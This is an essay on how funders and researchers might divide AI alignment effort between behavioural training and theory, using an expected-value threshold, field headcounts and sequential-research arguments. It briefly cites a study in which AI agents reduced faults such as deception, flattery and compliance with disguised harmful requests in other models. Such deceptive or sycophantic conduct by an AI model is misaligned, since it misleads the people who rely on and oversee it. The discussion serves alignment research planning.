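Outsiders usually can't judge a theorem or an experiment in detail, but they can compare what researchers said they would do with what happened. Wentworth once wrote that when theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly, the theory may be losing touch with reality. He had noticed a mild case of this in his own work but wasn't worried yet. A critic says Wentworth later tried and failed to turn the theory into a practical product. One failed product doesn't refute a theory, but a funder should expect the next forecast to account for the failure.

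A theoretical agenda has probably stalled if its researchers can't name an important idea they have abandoned in the past two years and explain what was wrong with it. Alice's few months of work on eliciting latent knowledge were more informative than a long series of papers that all keep the same unrealistic assumption. Definitions that change only after somebody finds an awkward example are also a bad sign, as are results that nobody outside the group uses or tries to break. A year without a publication is much weaker evidence of a stall, since Altair never promised quick results.

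An experimental agenda can stall while its scores are still rising, as Nanda's team found with sparse autoencoders. An outsider can ask the researchers what a higher score would let developers do that they can't do now. The score may not mean much if the researchers have no answer, have never compared their method with simply asking the model, have used the same proxy task for several generations of models, or have to readjust their tool for each new model before it works.

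Researchers of either kind can usually find a reason to continue when funding is about to run out, so a funder should ask them at the start to write down what would make them stop. Gao's team, for example, could name the most computing power that readable models could require and still be worth pursuing. Altair could name a feature of today's language models that his theory ought to explain, and a date by which he expects to have tried to explain it.

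## Dividing effort under uncertainty

Someone can be fairly sure that capabilities will outrun alignment and still do more good by working on behavioural training. The choice also depends on how much one more person would achieve in each kind of work, both if the prediction is right and if it is wrong.

### A threshold for one more researcher

Let *p* be the probability that the generalisation claim holds. Four more numbers describe what an extra researcher would add:

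| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural work** | *b*₁ | *b*₀ |
| **Understanding-based work** | *u*₁ | *u*₀ |

Any unit will do, such as the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, as long as it is the same for all four.

The expected value of an extra person is *p* *b*₁ + (1 − *p*) *b*₀ in behavioural work and *p* *u*₁ + (1 − *p*) *u*₀ in understanding-based work. The second is larger when

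*p* (*u*₁ − *b*₁) > (1 − *p*)(*b*₀ − *u*₀)

Suppose both differences are positive, so that each kind of work is better in one of the two cases. The extra researcher should then choose understanding-based work if *p* is above

*p*\* = (*b*₀ − *u*₀) / [(*b*₀ − *u*₀) + (*u*₁ − *b*₁)]

With the invented values *b*₀ = 2.0, *b*₁ = 0.1, *u*₀ = 0.3 and *u*₁ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.7/2.1, or about 0.81. A researcher who is 70 per cent sure of the claim should therefore still do behavioural work. They think it will probably be nearly useless, but it would achieve so much if the claim were false that the 30 per cent chance of this matters more.

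Now suppose understanding-based work is so neglected that one more person adds three times as much. With *u*₀ = 0.9 and *u*₁ = 1.5, the threshold falls to 1.1/2.5, or 0.44, and the same researcher should switch.

If *u*₁ is no larger than *b*₁, a researcher gains nothing by switching, even if certain that the claim is true.

The formula can also start from a probability. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view about a 20 per cent chance of being right. At that probability, understanding-based work is the better choice only if its advantage if Soares is right is more than four times its disadvantage if he is wrong.

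Understanding-based work also includes very different projects, and one of them may be a good compromise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pragmatic interpretability is worth 0.3 if the claim is true and 1.6 if it is false, while agent foundations is worth 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If behavioural work keeps its original values, it is the best choice when the probability that the claim is true is below 0.67. Pragmatic interpretability is best between 0.67 and 0.83, and agent foundations is best above 0.83.

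### Who disputes which number

Pope and Millidge mostly argue about *p*. Many other disagreements in the field are really about the remaining four numbers, and people who agree on *p* could still make opposite choices.

People who expect a sharp left turn put *b*₁ close to zero, while someone who expects capabilities to pull ahead gradually would put it much higher. It's easy to mix up the two views. A person might be 80 per cent sure that capabilities will pull ahead gradually, then combine that 80 per cent with the low *b*₁ that only a sharp left turn justifies.

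Aschenbrenner and the critic of Altair's essay dispute *u*₁ because they doubt that theory, with so little feedback, would produce anything usable even if the world needed it. Soares doesn't put *u*₁ very high either, given his estimate that the theory would take about a century at the old pace. He favours theory because he thinks the alternatives are worth even less.

That position is weaker than it sounds. If *b*₁ is 0.01 and *u*₁ is 0.05, understanding-based work is five times as valuable when the claim is true, but with the original *b*₀ and *u*₀ the threshold rises to 0.98, because it depends on the difference between *b*₁ and *u*₁, not their ratio. To favour understanding-based work, someone who is pessimistic about every approach must be almost certain of the claim, or think that behavioural work has little to offer even if the claim is false.

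If the claim is false, feedback training mostly works, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for it anyway. One more researcher might then add little, so *b*₀ could be low even though the work as a whole is very valuable.

The DeepMind interpretability team would presumably dispute a low *u*₀, since its tools already help with current models. Agent foundations has no comparable record, so the case for it depends much more on *u*₁.

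### Where people work now

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on most of the agendas it lists, in full-time equivalents:

| Agenda | Estimated researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, which adjusts models by training on their outputs | more than 500 |
| Safeguards that filter or monitor a model in use | more than 100 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
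| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents, on whether a system that modifies itself keeps its goals | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

The review has no figure for agent foundations as a whole. In a comment on the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Altair estimated that his own group averaged about two people that year.

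These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, aren't specialists in most of them, and used only public information. They say they mostly find work that people can already write papers about, so they may undercount theorists. Some researchers also appear under several headings, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

Even so, the three theoretical agendas in the table have between 5 and 23 people, while iterative alignment has more than 500. The review also lists assumptions that must hold for iterative alignment to be enough, including that progress is generally smooth and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. The largest group in the field is therefore working on the agenda that would be weakened most if the generalisation claim is true.

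Neglect is a good reason to work on theory but a poor one to work on interpretability, which already has hundreds of researchers. If an extra researcher's value were inversely proportional to the number already in the field, and the fields were otherwise equal, the eleventh person on natural abstractions would add about fifty times as much as the 501st on iterative alignment. The fields probably aren't otherwise equal, since one may be small because capable people looked at it and saw no way to make progress.

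At each of the five large AI companies that the review compares, fewer than 5 per cent of staff are on safety teams. A funder who moves a few people from behavioural work to theory is therefore rearranging a small group.

### Research that has to proceed in sequence

The formula gives a researcher's contribution the same value whenever they make it. Soares thinks the timing matters a lot, because some alignment research has to be done in sequence, however many people are available. Hundreds of people can work in parallel to observe how models behave. Theory is harder to divide among people, since researchers may need one idea before they can see the next question.

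He illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings the AI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all the divisible work.

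Soares replies to people who advance capabilities and justify it by the alignment research they do along the way. He imagines one of them arguing that a short time at the end will be enough, because dangerous systems will attract the best scientists and plenty of money. He answers that some ideas, such as general relativity, seem to need a person to rethink a subject for several years. Fields also tend to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation of researchers replaces them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, they won't fit into five years, even with a large budget.

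One commenter objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide. Engineering is easier to divide, the commenter argued, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, a large number of engineers could help.

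Another commenter asked whether building a dangerous AI also requires steps that must happen in order. If it does, alignment researchers who help only with the parts of capabilities research that can be done in parallel wouldn't make dangerous AI arrive much sooner.

If Soares's model is roughly right, sequential research should start early, while divisible research can wait until there is more money or urgency. Starting early doesn't necessarily take many people. Four researchers could cover all four long pieces, and a fifth would help only by replacing one of the four or trying a different approach to one of the pieces.

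Short timelines can reverse the conclusion. If the AI is ten years away, a 25-year research project started now won't be finished in time, so it adds nothing unless partial results are useful. In the first invented example, *u*₁ was 0.5. If that is the theory's value when it's ready in time, and the chance of that is only 50%, the expected *u*₁ is 0.25 and the threshold rises from 0.81 to 0.92. If the chance is 20%, the expected *u*₁ falls to 0.1, the same as *b*₁, and no degree of belief in the claim is enough.

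People also disagree about which future to plan for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a DeepMind team, particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, because it considers futures with such short timelines the most important to influence. Soares expects that most of the futures that go well are ones that had more time. Both views can be reasonable. If a short timeline leaves some chance of success, planning for it is urgent, but if it leaves almost none, researchers should plan for the futures in which their work could still matter.

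### Automated researchers

AI systems have started to make one kind of alignment research much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026) assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in other models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and then had about 30 minutes on one powerful chip to train the model. Its score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

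(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the hidden benchmark. The best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The results did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so success depends heavily on how people choose the benchmarks.

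Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for the task. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

The comparison is biased towards the agents because they could test a method and improve it, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't lose much by working without one.

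An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while human participants earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the models, and eight hours of one person's time costs $1,200.

This affects the choice differently for researchers and funders. A person who can do only what these agents do adds less than before. If *b*₀ for such a person falls from 2.0 to 0.8 and the other invented numbers stay the same, the threshold drops from 0.81 to 0.56. A funder gets more behavioural research for each dollar, which could be a reason to buy more of it. People are still useful for deciding which faults matter and building benchmarks that measure them properly.

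The results raise *b*₁ much less. The agents could improve only what somebody already knew how to measure, and Soares expects good scores on such measures before a sharp left turn. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks exist for them. They contrast this with work that is hard to supervise, such as finding information a model has but doesn't report, where the people judging the work might miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

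It's also unclear how far large numbers of AI researchers would speed up sequential work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. For example, he says a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. Copies of one AI model also tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

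In Soares's model, a million AI researchers who think at human speed would still need 25 years for each of the long pieces. If they thought ten times as fast, they might need two and a half years, provided they never had to wait for an experiment. So faster thinking or better ideas offer more hope for theory than a larger number of AI researchers. Trammell accepts that AI researchers may improve in both ways and become easier to coordinate, and he doesn't conclude that these limits will necessarily delay rapid AI progress.

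Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, acknowledged in 2022 that the same systems could speed up capabilities research. He thought machine learning research would be automated anyway once models were good enough, so building an assistant for alignment might not change the overall pace. A critic answered that this doesn't make the outcome safe. If an aligned system is harder to build than an unaligned one, a tool that helps equally with both could still leave alignment further behind.

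### Spreading the bets

The main reason to split the effort is that the first few people in a field usually add more than the next few hundred. Uncertainty alone does not justify splitting it. If every extra researcher added the same amount regardless of how many were already there, a funder who wanted the best expected result should put everyone on the work with the highest expected value.

If doubling the number of people in a field always adds the same value, the best split is proportional to the expected value of each kind of work. With the first set of invented numbers and a *p* of 0.5, behavioural work has an expected value of 1.05 and understanding-based work 0.4, so the funder should put about 72 per cent of researchers on behavioural work and 28 per cent on understanding. Some researchers should work on understanding even though 0.5 is well below the threshold of 0.81, because the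 threshold applies only to where the next person should go, and that changes as people move.

Backing many projects helps less if they all depend on the same assumption. Ten independent projects that each have a 5 per cent chance of success give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that all ten rely on an assumption that is only 10 per cent likely to be true, and that each would independently succeed half the time if it were. Each project still has a 5 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 per cent. A funder who backs ten theories of agency should ask whether they all assume that powerful AI systems will resemble ideal agents.

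Soares suggests that theorists often can't be combined into a larger effort because each follows their own intuition. If every approach would take 30 years to work, adding new ones doesn't bring the first solution any closer. One reader replied that approaches may differ enormously in quality, so trying more of them would greatly improve the best one found. Both points can be right, since a funder may gain a lot from a wide search and still have to wait for the best approach to produce a solution.

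In March 2023, Anthropic described a plan for spreading its work across easy and hard scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as feedback training are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, alignment is possible but takes a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In pessimistic ones, people can't control systems much more capable than themselves, and Anthropic said its role would be to provide evidence of this and raise the alarm. The company acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

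That makes the plan hard to follow. A company that waits for evidence before it shifts effort towards the hard scenarios might get it too late, and in the meantime would see good results that fit both easy and hard scenarios. The plan's main response to the worst scenarios was to persuade others to stop, and a company that sells AI systems has a financial reason to be slow to conclude that stopping is necessary.

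By April 2026, Anthropic was looking to AI for help with alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help build their successors could also help align them, and what people will do once models become smarter than humans. This approach best fits the intermediate scenarios, where alignment takes a lot of work but people can check whether the work succeeded. It offers less protection if the important failures don't show up in any test.

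### Personal fit

The four numbers are for an average researcher, and individual researchers differ from each other by more than the averages do. Someone three times as good as average at behavioural work would have a *b*₀ of 6.0 and a *b*₁ of 0.3 in the first example, which raises their threshold to 0.97. Someone three times as good at theory would have a threshold of 0.44, the same threshold as if the field were three times as neglected.

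The DeepMind team chose its new direction partly by looking for safety problems where it helps to manipulate a model's internal values or to investigate one strange behaviour in depth. The team thinks that other interpretability researchers have similar strengths, but that people should work out their own.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warns people considering the hardest problems that they will probably struggle to get funding, jobs and collaborators, since the problems are hard even to explain. He suggests doing some easily understood work alongside them. He also thinks it is much better to admit that these difficulties are too much to take on than to take a loosely related job and come to believe that it addresses the hard part. For a funder, this means that the supply of suitable people may limit theoretical work more than money does, and that grants can attract people who would do better elsewhere.

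### Leaving technical research

A person who accepts the claim can also work on something other than the two kinds of research. Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved most of its effort elsewhere. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on. The institute had become increasingly pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, according to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024). It still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications team, and it set up a new team for technical questions of governance.

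Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will prevent a misaligned system from destroying humanity.

MIRI's decision shows that expecting capabilities to outrun alignment is not enough to determine how to divide effort. The institute had spent years on theory and was more convinced of the danger than almost anyone, yet this conviction led it to do less theory. In the formula, its *p* was high but its *u*₁ had become very small, because it no longer expected the research to be ready in time.

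Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks that stopping research that advances capabilities is more important than working on alignment directly, and that trying to increase human intelligence is also a better use of effort. Altair also ranks slowing AI down above adding people to his own field.

A slowdown would help sequential research most, because money can't replace the time it needs. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a treaty delays it by ten. In Soares's model, the pieces of research that take 25 years become possible. The 900 person-years of divisible research were possible anyway, but the delay reduces the number of people needed to finish them in time from 45 to 30.

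People who expect a gradual change would benefit too, since developers under less pressure from rivals could fix the causes of failures instead of patching them. But a complete halt would stop the supply of more capable models, which behavioural and interpretability researchers need to find out whether their methods keep working. If the generalisation claim is false, a long delay would mainly postpone whatever good the technology could do.

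Policy work also has its own version of *u*₁, which depends on whether governments would agree to a slowdown and enforce it. It requires different skills from technical research, and one reader of MIRI's announcement wondered whether staff probably hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to policy. A mathematician who gives up theory to become an average lobbyist may not help much.

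Long-term theory and efforts to gain time make each other more valuable. Theory that needs 25 years is worth more if someone has a realistic chance of obtaining those years. A delay is worth more if people are already doing the research that benefits most from it, because that research can't make up for a late start.
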